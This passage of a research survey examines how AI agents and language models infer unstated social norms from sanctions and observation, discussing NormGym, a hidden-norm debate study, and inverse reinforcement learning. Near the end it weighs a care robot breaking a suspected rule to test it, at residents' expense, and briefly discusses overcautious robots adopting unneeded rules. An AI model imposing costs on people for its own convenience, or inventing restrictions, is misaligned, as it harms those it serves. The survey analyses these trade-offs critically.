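Hints improved isolation only slightly. The much larger difference in deaths probably has more to do with vaccination, which the norm did not cover. Tzeng and colleagues count any behaviour shared by more than 90% of agents as a norm, so they say a vaccination norm emerged. They also say the agents learned to get vaccinated because it maximised their payoff. Since nobody disapproved of the unvaccinated, vaccination was a regularity rather than a norm in the sense of a shared rule.

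The table also can't show that hints work better than explicit warnings, because Nest agents received an immediate emotional reward or penalty along with the hint, and Tell agents did not. Emote agents received the emotional reward or penalty without the warning and did worse than Penalty agents on most measures, so the advantage may come from combining the two.

Tzeng and colleagues built into their simulation the rule that infected agents must stay out of public places, and the agents who enforced it already knew it. Every signal was honest, and every agent could interpret it. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) describes an earlier system that made similar assumptions. In its simulated queue outside a grocery store, agents reacted with anger or disdain to anyone who jumped ahead. Both systems model how soft disapproval can change behaviour, but a newcomer would first have to notice the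 disapproval and work out the reason for it.

### Successors in 2026

Most of these designs turn a sanction into a number that an agent tries to increase or reduce. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Leibo and colleagues, instead treats a sanction as a piece of language or a symbolic act that changes how a predictive model predicts a situation will continue. Whether a gesture expresses approval or disapproval is itself a convention that the agent has to learn, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents knew from the start which events were sanctions. The main audience for a sanction may be the onlookers. The paper gives the example of gossip, from which someone can learn how to behave in a situation they have never been in. A care robot could similarly learn from an orderly's complaint about a visitor, without having watched the visit.

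*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) studies the same learning agents using evolutionary game theory. It draws on correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others obey. This could help explain how the agents select one norm over another and then keep to it, which Vinitsky and colleagues left open.

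Li and colleagues keep the public sanctions, but their newcomers are language-model agents that join a community with an existing norm. Invented norms are useful for testing such agents because they are unlikely to appear in the training data. Wynn and colleagues use 48 silly norms for this reason.

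## How well language-model agents infer unfamiliar rules

A language model has learned a lot about how people behave from its training data, so it can follow a group's rule without having inferred it from observation. If a care robot that runs on such a model sees residents queue for snacks and joins the end of the line, it may have inferred the rule by watching them or learned in training that people queue. Li and colleagues point out that most existing tests measure what a model learned in training. One of them, Social IQa, asks multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, which a model can answer without observing anybody. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about games with visible payoffs, where a model may retrieve a strategy from its training data instead of working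 one out.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 avoid this problem by using invented silly rules. Seokhyun Baek and Gillian Hadfield worked on both, but the results seem to conflict on whether models confuse a group's rules with its habits.

### Fifty hidden norms in a café

Li and colleagues built NormGym, a test in which the newcomer enters a café on a grid with five to nine other agents. The agents wear orange, green or blue clothes to mark three social groups, and some norms treat these groups differently. The 50 norms fall into four families.

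| Family | Norms | What they regulate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent may go | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may move | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Where agents stand in a queue | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a shared resource | At most two agents may be in a marked zone |

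The model, acting as the newcomer, has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, it receives a picture of the café and a list of everyone's positions, and then moves or waits. A red cross marks any agent that has just broken the norm. Simple planning programs control the other agents, and one of them ignores the norm so that the model can see violations. The prompt says that a social norm may apply and instructs the model to infer it. The model earns 10 points for each of two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and loses 20 for each violation. After every step, it also writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is.

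The researchers then keep the last guess fixed and test the newcomer in six new episodes, three in the café and three in a place it has not seen, such as a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm and the newcomer cannot comply by accident. Joint success means the newcomer reaches both goals within 100 steps and never breaks the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in unseen places |
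|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open-weight models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models' main difficulty was working out what the norm was. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule in the café, it did 47 percentage points better and failed in only 9% of episodes. The models applied what they did learn fairly well in new places.

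The human figure shows that people can solve the task, but not how well they usually do, because the researchers report only the best participant's result for each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. Each model had one attempt at each norm.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because each score depends on only 50 attempts at learning and its standard error could be as high as seven percentage points. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance, though its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro probably isn't. The lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also comes entirely from the queuing norms, where Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%. In the other three families combined, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead, with 55% against 50%.

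Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners from scratch for a million steps on each norm. The better of two designs reached 12.7% joint success. Without penalties for violations and collisions, these learners completed nearly every task in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps and rarely finished the task.

### What the models learned from

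To see how the models' guesses developed, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every guess on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with 70% of a sample of its ratings and disagreed with 14%. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps but little after that, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

Guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. Every violation in NormGym brings a red cross, but the other agents made 173 such moves between steps 40 and 96 without receiving one. Any of these moves was enough to refute the guess, yet the model dropped it only after being sanctioned for a move of its own.

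Part of the difference between the newcomer's own violations and those of others may come from how the researchers built the agents' memory. The prompt includes a written notice when the newcomer has received a sanction, along with a record of the last ten steps and up to five of the newcomer's older violations. Sanctions on other agents appear only as red crosses in the current picture, so the model has no record of a cross one step later unless it mentioned the cross in its notes. These memory limits don't account for the 173 moves, since the model could have refuted its belief at any step by noticing that somebody had moved and no cross had appeared.

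Most people in the same test said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes. An agent that learns mainly from its own violations has little chance to discover that a rule it believes in is too strict, because as long as it obeys an imaginary rule, it never finds out that breaking it would have no consequences.

The models' final guesses contained many imaginary rules. Of the separate rules that Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% had no basis in the norm, and another 29% only repeated instructions from the prompt, such as avoiding collisions. In one case, it described the correct queue but added that agents had to leave by a certain route and keep out of several areas. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner also accepted more false rules than real ones.

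Training on the task helped only slightly. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that had no joint successes before training, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They compared four kinds of exercise:

- Choosing the true norm from a list raised joint success to 3.9%.
- Choosing permitted actions raised it to 2.0%.
- Judging whether another agent's move broke the norm left it at zero.
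- Combining the last two exercises raised it to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes.

The model got better at the training exercises. For example, its accuracy in judging other agents' moves rose from 53% to 80%. But it still hardly changed its guesses in response to what other agents did. The result comes from a single small model, so it does not show whether similar training would help a larger one.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

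Wynn and colleagues tested newcomers in discussions with two established agents. The newcomer ran Gemma-3 4B, a small open-weight model, and the established agents both ran GPT-5 Nano. The three worked through 50 difficult multiple-choice questions, discussing each over three rounds. If the newcomer's last message followed the group's hidden norm, the other two shared their reasoning with it, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise they replied "No response". The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the questions went on.

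All 48 norms concern the form of a message. One requires a star symbol, another requires the word "true" exactly twice, and another requires the invented word "drendal" in place of "and".

In the memory-only baseline, the newcomer received only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even with a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that remembering past debates is not enough. However, the baseline prompt never mentions that a norm might exist. It only tells the newcomer to look for constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others are unwilling to engage. A model could easily take this as advice to be friendlier or to argue better.

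The researchers then added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the group's norm. The module can run on a stronger model than the newcomer does. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit gives a model transcripts of earlier debates and asks it to make the draft consistent with the communication patterns in them. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit asks for a short description of the norm and then edits the draft to satisfy it.
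- Contrastive compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for the difference. It checks its hypothesis against new debates and revises it if necessary.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what the newcomer believes the norm to be, what it is unsure about, and what each of the other agents seems to believe and enforce. It combines these into one hypothesis.

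Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit varied widely by model, from 6% with Qwen3 8B and 12% with GPT-5 Nano to 63% with Gemma 4 31B. If the model described the norm wrongly in the first step, the second step applied the wrong rule.

Compliance also depended on the type of norm. Newcomers followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, 61% of the time, but followed norms that required an exact number of words or paragraphs only 17% of the time. The module may have found the norm even when compliance was low, because a model can miscount even when the module has correctly identified a rule such as that "true" must appear exactly twice. Rates can differ widely even between equally complicated rules. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but less than 2% of the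 time when the required word was "zorbax".

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. The Contrastive module's editing prompt asks for plain text without special characters, but a third of the 48 norms require a symbol or an emoji. This conflict could explain some of the cases in which the module never followed the norm.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual group members their own habits, taken from the same list as the norms. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were to include a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module identified the lightning bolt, but its description of the norm also required the other three.

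This was typical. Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. A more accurate description of the norm didn't prevent the copying. The two modules designed to use the group's refusals, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied the habits somewhat less.

Some of this copying is reasonable. A newcomer that includes every unusual feature of the group's messages gets into the debate, and including the extra features has almost no downside. Direct Edit also copies because it is prompted to match the patterns in the transcripts and isn't told that only some of them matter. And in a group with just two established members, one member's habit can appear in half of the messages the newcomer sees.

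An agent that always copies every feature never learns which ones it could leave out. To test whether the star matters, it would have to send a message with the lightning bolt but not the star. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should consider whether each feature matters.

To discourage pointless copying, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits. One opened every message with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another listed at least twelve numbered steps before answering. The researchers told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, so both had a good reason to ignore these habits. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply in nearly every combination, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model.

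The researchers infer from the results that the models went on copying, because the drop was largest for the combinations that had copied most when copying was free. This is plausible, but long sonnets and lists could also have hidden the norm among irrelevant text, so a newcomer might have failed to find the norm even without copying anything.

### The comparison with children

People also copy actions that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched someone open a transparent puzzle box. The children repeated steps that visibly did nothing, and later studies found the same in adults. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skipped such steps.

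Wynn and colleagues argue that children copy for a better reason than language models do. When children see an adult do something pointless on purpose, they often conclude that this is the proper way to do it. They also copy selectively. In an experiment by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying used up valuable material. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* adds that children copy differently depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention. The language models in the debate did not become more selective when copying had a drawback.

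People are not always selective either. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that adults and children who did not know they were in an experiment copied irrelevant actions almost indiscriminately. One explanation it discusses is that people copy everything at first and drop the unnecessary parts with experience. A newcomer in the debate has much less opportunity to do this, because it can't tell from "No response" which part of a message was wrong. No children took part in the debate task, so the comparison shows only that children can respond to a downside in some situations and that these models did not in this one.

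### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model confuses habits with norms. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional habit that nobody enforced. The model still had a 100% success rate on six of the norms. The newcomers in the debate study, by contrast, copied habits freely. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

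| | NormGym | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Models that inferred the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly smaller models, such as Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B |
| Agents with the habit | All the others | Individual members |
| Sanction | A red cross right after the forbidden move | "No response" to a whole message |
| Norms | Eight that the model had already mastered | Norms from the general list of 48 |
| Main measure | Reaching both goals without a violation | How often the newcomer copied a habit |

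The studies partly disagree because they measured different things. For some norms in NormGym, the habit was to pause after every move. A newcomer that copied it would take about twice as long, but could still reach both goals without a violation and count as fully successful. For other norms, the habit was to leave by the same door as everyone else. The newcomer's instructions already specified which door to use, so it had little reason to copy the others. The success rate therefore shows that the habits seldom interfered with following the norm, but not that the model never copied them.

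The model's stated guesses are better evidence. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol never named the added habit as the norm. But its performance fell on two norms that forbade using a particular door. In one case, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of a rule about queuing and right of way, which comes close to mistaking the habit for a norm.

The difference in sanctions probably also matters. If the newcomer in the café takes two steps in a row and no red cross appears, it can conclude that pausing is not required. In the debate, a refusal applies to a whole message, which may differ from the others' messages in dozens of ways, and the refusal does not show which difference caused it. Modules designed to use refusals copied less, which is consistent with this explanation.

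It is less clear whether stronger models are better at ignoring habits. GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than the small models in the debate, but better norm-following there went together with more copying. Perhaps this tendency reverses in more capable models, but neither study shows this. The small models' results in NormGym can't settle the question because these models almost never learn a norm there.

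The choice of norms also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol because the researchers selected ones it had already mastered, so its results describe its best case. A fairer comparison would use the same model in both studies and count how often it copied the pauses in the café.

### Results from simulated group chats

Two other 2026 studies tested models in simulated group chats, with norms that a real group of friends or colleagues might have. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave each model a transcript in which everyone followed an unstated norm, then asked it to write the next message. In one group, for instance, members respond to bad news with practical advice instead of sympathy. To rule out prior knowledge, the researchers first gave a model the same final message without the examples, and discarded the scenario if the model followed the norm anyway. They kept 38 scenarios and tested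 eight models, including Claude Fable 5, which was not part of NormGym.

With an ordinary prompt, Claude Fable 5 followed the hidden norm in 47.4% of scenarios, and most of the other models did so in fewer than 37%. The researchers then told the models that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm relevant to the last message. With this hint, Claude Fable 5's rate rose to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 improved by only ten percentage points, GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. The exact ranking is uncertain because each scenario counts for 2.6 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge.

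This helps explain the memory-only baseline's result in the debate, since its prompt didn't mention norms. Some models can find a norm in a conversation but don't look for one unless told to. Part of the benefit of the normative modules may therefore have come from telling the model that there was a norm to find, rather than from how the modules represented it. Testing memory with such a hint but no module would be a useful additional comparison.

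The chat results also limit what one can conclude from NormGym. Winiarek and colleagues included no sanctions, so the models could learn only from other people's compliance, the kind of evidence that barely changed the models' guesses in the café. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded in 24% of the café episodes, reached 84% in the chats. Models can evidently learn from compliance in some settings. This may be easier in written conversation than in a series of pictures. It may also help that the chat norms are of a familiar kind, though they are not a model's default behaviour.

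In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) let the conversation continue after a model broke a norm, so that other members could object. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, took back what it had said or changed its behaviour after 84% of these objections, compared with 58% to 72% for four open-weight models. Models responded more often to a direct complaint (80%) than to mockery (61%), perhaps because they did not always recognise mockery as disapproval. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more often the others had demonstrated the norm before the model's first violation, the less often the model broke it afterwards. The researchers found no such relationship for the open-weight models.

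Jacniacki and Bilski also compared pairs of opposite norms and found that the models' usual style often interfered with following the group's norm. Compliance was 99% in groups that used informal forms of address but 64% in groups that used formal ones. A test that included only informal groups would have made the models look almost perfect, even if they had learned nothing from the chat.

### Do definitions made for designed agents fit language models?

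*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that researchers cannot simply apply definitions of norms from older multi-agent research to language models. In that research, a norm usually counts as having emerged once 35% to 100% of the agents, depending on the study, have adopted a behaviour through a specified mechanism such as learning or punishment. This definition makes sense when the researchers have built the agents. The designers of EMIL-A know how it forms a normative belief because they wrote the module that does it. Nobody designed a corresponding part of a language model, and researchers don't know whether one exists.

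Anagnou and Salge also object to looking only for human abilities, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs, because models might sustain norms in some other way. Adding such abilities to a model doesn't solve the problem either, because an experiment with an architecture like CRSEC, which stores norms explicitly, mainly shows what agents do with the norms and mechanisms researchers put in. The debate study gives some support to this doubt about human-inspired designs, since its Theory of Mind module did worse than Direct Edit, which doesn't reason about beliefs.

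One proposed definition of a norm is based only on behaviour and has three requirements. A group must show a regularity in its behaviour, its members must maintain that regularity by affecting something that matters to one another, and similar groups must be able to settle on different regularities. To check the second requirement, a researcher would remove the members' means of rewarding or punishing one another and see whether the regularity disappeared.

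By this standard, the café in NormGym has no norm. If the red crosses disappeared, the scripted agents would still leave by the left door, because their program excludes every forbidden move. The established agents in the debate likewise follow their norm because they are prompted to. This would be a serious flaw in a study of how norms arise. It matters less for norm identification, where the newcomer only needs evidence from which to infer a rule, and the researchers need to know the correct rule to score the newcomer's answer.

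Anagnou and Salge note that experimenters usually tell models what is at stake, so the results don't show what models would treat as important without being told. In NormGym, the prompt says that a norm may apply and that each violation loses 20 points, but a robot in a care home would get no such warning. The 55.3% is therefore the success rate of a model that has been warned about a possible norm. The large effect of a hint in the group chats suggests that some models would do much worse without one.

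Anagnou and Salge also warn that a model may apologise for a violation, promise to change and then carry on as before. Jacniacki and Bilski's measure would count the apology alone as a successful response to the sanction. NormGym would still count the episode as a failure because of the next violation.

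## Why the evidence often fits more than one rule

Suppose there are two routes from the care home's common room to the garden, one through the dining room and one along the corridor. The residents all take the corridor, and a nurse turns back a visitor who tries the dining room. The rule could be "Do not go through the dining room" or "Go along the corridor". Because there are only two routes, both rules forbid the same walks, and the robot would see the same behaviour and reprimands under either. The rules are observationally equivalent, so the robot cannot tell them apart however long it watches.

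Cranefield and colleagues give an abstract version in which every route from a to d runs through b or c. "Do not go to b after a" and "go to c after a" then have identical effects. Their effects differ once a third route opens through a new node e, because only the first rule permits that route. In the care home, the third route could be a new door into the conservatory. The table is based on the assumption that people try to comply 90% of the time, choosing at random among the permitted routes. The rest of the time, they choose at random among all three.

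| Route taken | Probability under "go to c" | Probability under "do not go to b" |
|---|---|---|
| b (dining room) | 3% | 3% |
| c (corridor) | 93% | 48% |
| e (conservatory) | 3% | 48% |

One person walking through the conservatory multiplies the odds of the prohibition over the obligation by 14.5. About four people would have to use the corridor to cancel this out.

If the robot has already settled on the wrong rule, the new door also causes practical problems. A robot that wrongly believes in the obligation keeps taking the corridor even when the conservatory is quicker, and nobody corrects it because it is breaking no rule. A robot that wrongly believes in the prohibition breaks the real rule the first time it uses the new door. Before the door opened, both robots would have had perfect compliance scores. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* deliberately counts equivalent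 rules as equally good. This is fair for the task the observer has watched, but it doesn't measure how well either rule would work in the next task.

### Rules that contain other rules

One candidate rule is often a broader version of another. In the robot-arm task, the only green block was a square, so a ban on putting green squares in zone 1 had the same effect as a ban on putting any green block there. The observer's grammar gives the broader ban a higher prior probability, so the observer would still prefer that ban after a million runs of this task. To tell the two bans apart, it needs to see a task with a green block of another shape, such as a triangle. If the robot arm otherwise chooses zones at random, five runs in which the triangle stays out of zone 1 multiply the odds of the broader ban over the narrower one by 7.6.

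Methods that infer constraints from demonstrations break ties differently. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the behaviour. If "smallest" means forbidding as little as possible, this favours the ban on green squares. Both preferences are reasonable, but they come from the designers, so the observer learns nothing about the group from them.

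In the restaurant used to test the data-mining method, the observer may find that the rules "pay", "tip", and "pay, then tip" all fit the evidence perfectly, because every customer who escaped a sanction paid and then tipped, which satisfies all three. To tell the rules apart, the observer would have to see how the waiters react to a customer who pays without tipping and to one who tips before paying.

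Overlapping rules also make it easy to count the same evidence twice, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did with its rules about the dirty river. If one rule already accounts for the cleaning, the cleaning should not raise belief in an overlapping rule. Statisticians call this adjustment "explaining away". The researchers suggest judging rules individually, then combining the results into probabilities for whole sets of rules.

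### When more data helps

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, have studied this problem mathematically. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from describing the same preferences in different ways, for example by doubling every reward, and is mostly harmless. Experimental ambiguity arises when the observed behaviour would be optimal under two rewards that express different preferences. The ambiguity between the corridor rule and the dining-room rule is experimental, so observing people in a different building could resolve it.

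Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the fact that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. They then study agents that usually, but not always, choose better actions. For these agents, the rewards that explain the same behaviour differ by a term of the form

η(s) − γE[η(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, η is any function that assigns a number to each state, and E is the average over possible next states. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward is worth to the agent for each step it is delayed.

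Suppose γ is 0.9 and η is 10 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The term subtracts 9 points when someone enters the kitchen and adds 10 when they leave on the next step. Because of the delay, those 10 points are worth 9 on entering, so the two effects cancel. A person with this reward would behave like someone indifferent to the kitchen. But if a less patient person with γ = 0.5 had the same reward, the later 10 points would be worth only 5 to them, and they would tend to avoid the kitchen. Watching both people would therefore distinguish this reward from indifference.

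Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this when there are finitely many states and actions. The condition is easy to check, so an observer that knows how the environments work could find out whether a set of demonstrators is enough.

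Rules make the reward harder to identify. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when a constraint actually limits what agents do, even more rewards fit their behaviour than the formula above allows. A newcomer trying to learn both what people want and what rules they follow is therefore uncertain about both.

An observer that knows the reward but not the constraint could explain demonstrations of a single task by assuming that everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) finds that demonstrations of several tasks cover more of the possible situations and make the observer less likely to infer such an extreme constraint.

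However, varied tasks do not help the observer tell the states a rule forbids from the states where breaking it has become unavoidable. An agent that never breaks the rule enters neither. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes watching agents that move differently, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. If heavy robots stay three metres away from residents and light ones stay half a metre away, the rule that remains is not to come within half a metre. The paper leaves testing this idea to future work.

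All these results also depend on a correct model of how agents choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from several standard models before the observer draws false conclusions. An observer with plenty of varied data can still be confidently wrong if people don't choose the way it assumes.

### What it means when sanctions stop

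Suppose the robot has learned that visitors must ask before changing the television channel, and then sees no reprimands for a month. The household may have dropped the rule, every visitor may have asked, or some may not have asked but nobody was there to object.

These explanations affect the odds that the rule is still in force differently. If we ignore reprimands for unrelated reasons, each unpunished violation multiplies those odds by the probability that a violation would go unpunished if the rule were in force.

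| What the robot saw | Chance that a violation draws a reprimand | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | Any | Unchanged |
| Ten unpunished violations with staff in the room | 50% | Divided by about 1,000 |
| Ten unpunished violations with nobody else in the room | 0% | Unchanged |

The robot therefore has to record violations and possible witnesses as well as reprimands. Compliance can also be evidence of a rule. If visitors would ask half the time without a rule, then all of ten visitors asking is about 1,000 times as likely if there is a rule that everyone obeys. But people may keep asking out of habit after the rule is gone.

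The data-mining observer in the restaurant makes no such distinctions. It regularly rechecks its norms and deletes any that it can no longer infer from recent sanctions. In one test, the waiters stopped punishing customers at step 300. Agents began to drop the tipping norm at step 400, and all had dropped it by step 500. After the waiters resumed punishing at step 600, some agents had relearned the norm by step 700 and all had by step 850. Dropping the norm was reasonable in this test, because customers kept leaving without a tip and nobody reacted. But the procedure would also delete the norm if every customer tipped, because the waiters would have nobody to punish. A safer procedure would delete a norm only after people had broken it in front of those who used to object and nobody had reacted.

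The length of the observer's memory also affects whether it notices that a norm has changed. If it has seen 200 visitors ask and then 50 who did not, overall compliance is still 80%. If it remembers only the last 50, compliance is zero and the change is obvious. But an observer with a short memory also forgets what it learned at last year's fire drill. Alcaraz lists as a research question how to adapt to drifting norms without starting the learning again.

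While a group's norm is changing, there may be no single correct answer about which norm applies. *Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017) points out that members may not know whether others expect them to follow the old norm or the new one. A change in the official rules may not settle the question either. The paper gives the example of army officers who kept duelling after it became illegal, because their social norm still required them to defend their honour.

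### Sanctions that mislead

Haynes and colleagues identify three obstacles to learning from sanctions: violations may be rare, the reaction may come much later, and a newcomer may not recognise it. Jacniacki and Bilski describe a group of college friends who prefer to joke when one of them shares bad news. If a newcomer responds with sympathy, the others may turn it into a joke, ignore it or gossip about it later. The newcomer could easily take the joke as a sign of acceptance and would never hear the gossip.

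When reactions are delayed, it is unclear which act each one refers to. Cranefield and colleagues note that an observer allowing for delays would have to consider the possible matches between reactions and earlier violations. With three reprimands and five earlier acts that might have caused them, there are 60 ways to match each reprimand to a different act. The observer must also allow for reprimands unrelated to any of the five acts.

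A reprimand can also come from a personal grudge or an honest mistake, as when a nurse didn't hear the visitor ask. An observer can guard against a grudge by giving more weight to reprimands from several people than to repeated ones from the same person. Cranefield and colleagues also suggest taking account of who is trustworthy, but this is harder for a newcomer, which may need to know the norms before it can tell who usually obeys them. It could start with people's reputations from other settings.

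If subgroups have different rules, pooling the evidence may hide all of them. Suppose residents upstairs must take off their shoes indoors, while those downstairs keep theirs on. A robot that combines the floors sees about half of the residents comply and may conclude that there is no rule. It should compare the floors, but it could also group its observations by age, clothing, job or time of day. If it tried 20 irrelevant groupings, each with a 5% chance of producing a false pattern, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

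Li and colleagues removed most of these difficulties from NormGym, where the norm is fixed and every sanction is public and immediate. The best language model still succeeded in only about 55% of the episodes set in a familiar layout, so learning norms in real communities could be considerably harder.

### Asking members of the group

An observer that can't decide between two rules may be able to ask another agent. In the restaurant simulation, agents ask a nearby agent whether their highest-scoring candidate is a norm, then continue down the list. Inferring candidates first lets them ask a precise question. It also gives them some protection against lies, since they ask only about rules with some support in what they have seen.

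This protection is limited when there are many candidates. Suppose an observer has nine candidate rules, as in the restaurant at the strictest setting, only one of them is real, and each member wrongly confirms a false rule 10% of the time. If the observer asked one person about all nine, it would have a 57% chance of accepting at least one of the eight false rules. Asking three people about each rule and following the majority would reduce that risk to 20%, and asking five would reduce it to about 7%.

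These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. If three members learned the rule from the same misinformed colleague, asking all three is hardly better than asking one. Choosing people with different roles, or people who have reprimanded others themselves, would help, although a robot that asks across subgroups may get different answers that are all correct.

A question is also more useful if its answer depends on which candidate rule is correct. If the observer asks a waiter whether customers must pay, he will truthfully say yes, but this doesn't explain why he shouted at someone who had paid. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone would mind if a customer paid but left no tip. Similarly, the care robot could ask whether residents may use the conservatory instead of whether they must use the corridor.

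Neither of the main 2026 tests of unfamiliar norms measures whether a model would notice that its evidence was ambiguous and ask a good question. The newcomer in NormGym can only move in four directions or wait. In the debate that Wynn and colleagues built, the newcomer has to learn by observing and taking part.

### Testing a rule by breaking it

An observer can also do what a candidate rule forbids and see whether anyone objects. This produces evidence that the group's normal behaviour may never provide. In NormGym, the models' guesses improved most after the models themselves broke a rule.

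In a setting like the debate, a newcomer can find the required feature efficiently by testing several at once. Suppose the group's messages contain four unusual features, only one of which is required. The newcomer sends a message that leaves out two of them. If the others refuse to answer, the required feature is one of the two left out. Otherwise, it is one of the two kept. A second message identifies it, and with eight features the newcomer would need three messages. This works only if a single feature is required and the group consistently refuses to answer messages that lack it.

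Other people may bear the consequences of such tests. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that an apparent rule against using a quiet passage does not exist, and that avoiding the passage takes an extra minute a day. If the rule does exist, using the passage once disturbs a resident, which the home considers as bad as 20 lost minutes. The expected harm from the test is then equivalent to six lost minutes, and the expected saving is 0.7 minutes a day, so the saving outweighs the harm after about nine days. But the resident would lose sleep for a test that saves the robot time. If the possible rule were about medicines, the harm from a single test could outweigh any saving.

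Li and colleagues found that weaker newcomers lengthened other agents' routes and reduced their average reward. Weaker models also collided with others more often, so the study did not isolate the effect of violations, but it does show that a newcomer's mistakes affect those around it. Testing is easiest to justify when the act is harmless, the observer can undo it and asking isn't possible. Someone else must also be there to see the act, because using an empty passage without being reprimanded proves very little.

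### Waiting and acting cautiously

Waiting for a more informative situation avoids both the harm of a test and the risk of a false answer. The robot could watch where people go once the conservatory door opens or when the corridor is closed for cleaning. It can speed this up by choosing what to watch. Seeing one resident who has a choice is more useful than seeing 50 more take the corridor while the door is locked. But such a situation may never come, especially if the group takes care to prevent it, as the orchard's cleaners did by never letting the river get very dirty.

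In the meantime, the robot can often obey several candidates at once. By taking the corridor, it complies with both "Go along the corridor" and "Do not go through the dining room" without having to determine which is right. Cranefield and colleagues' observer similarly adopted 18 candidate norms, far more than actually existed. A less cautious observer would adopt a norm only if it was more likely than there being no norm.

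A cautious robot that obeys every rule that might apply has fewer plans to choose from as the list of rules grows. If each of 18 rules independently excluded a tenth of the robot's plans, only 15% of the plans would be left. An overcautious robot also learns little, because nobody tells it that the plans it avoided were allowed.

The robot can reduce this burden by considering how serious each violation would be. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a cupboard is off limits because it contains medicines, and that opening it would then do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units, so the robot should leave the cupboard closed if the benefit of opening it is only 1 unit. If there is a 60% chance that using the television breaks a rule, and breaking it would do 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is only 0.6 units. An agent that obeyed only rules it was at least 95% sure of would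 ignore both, including the one whose violation could do serious harm.

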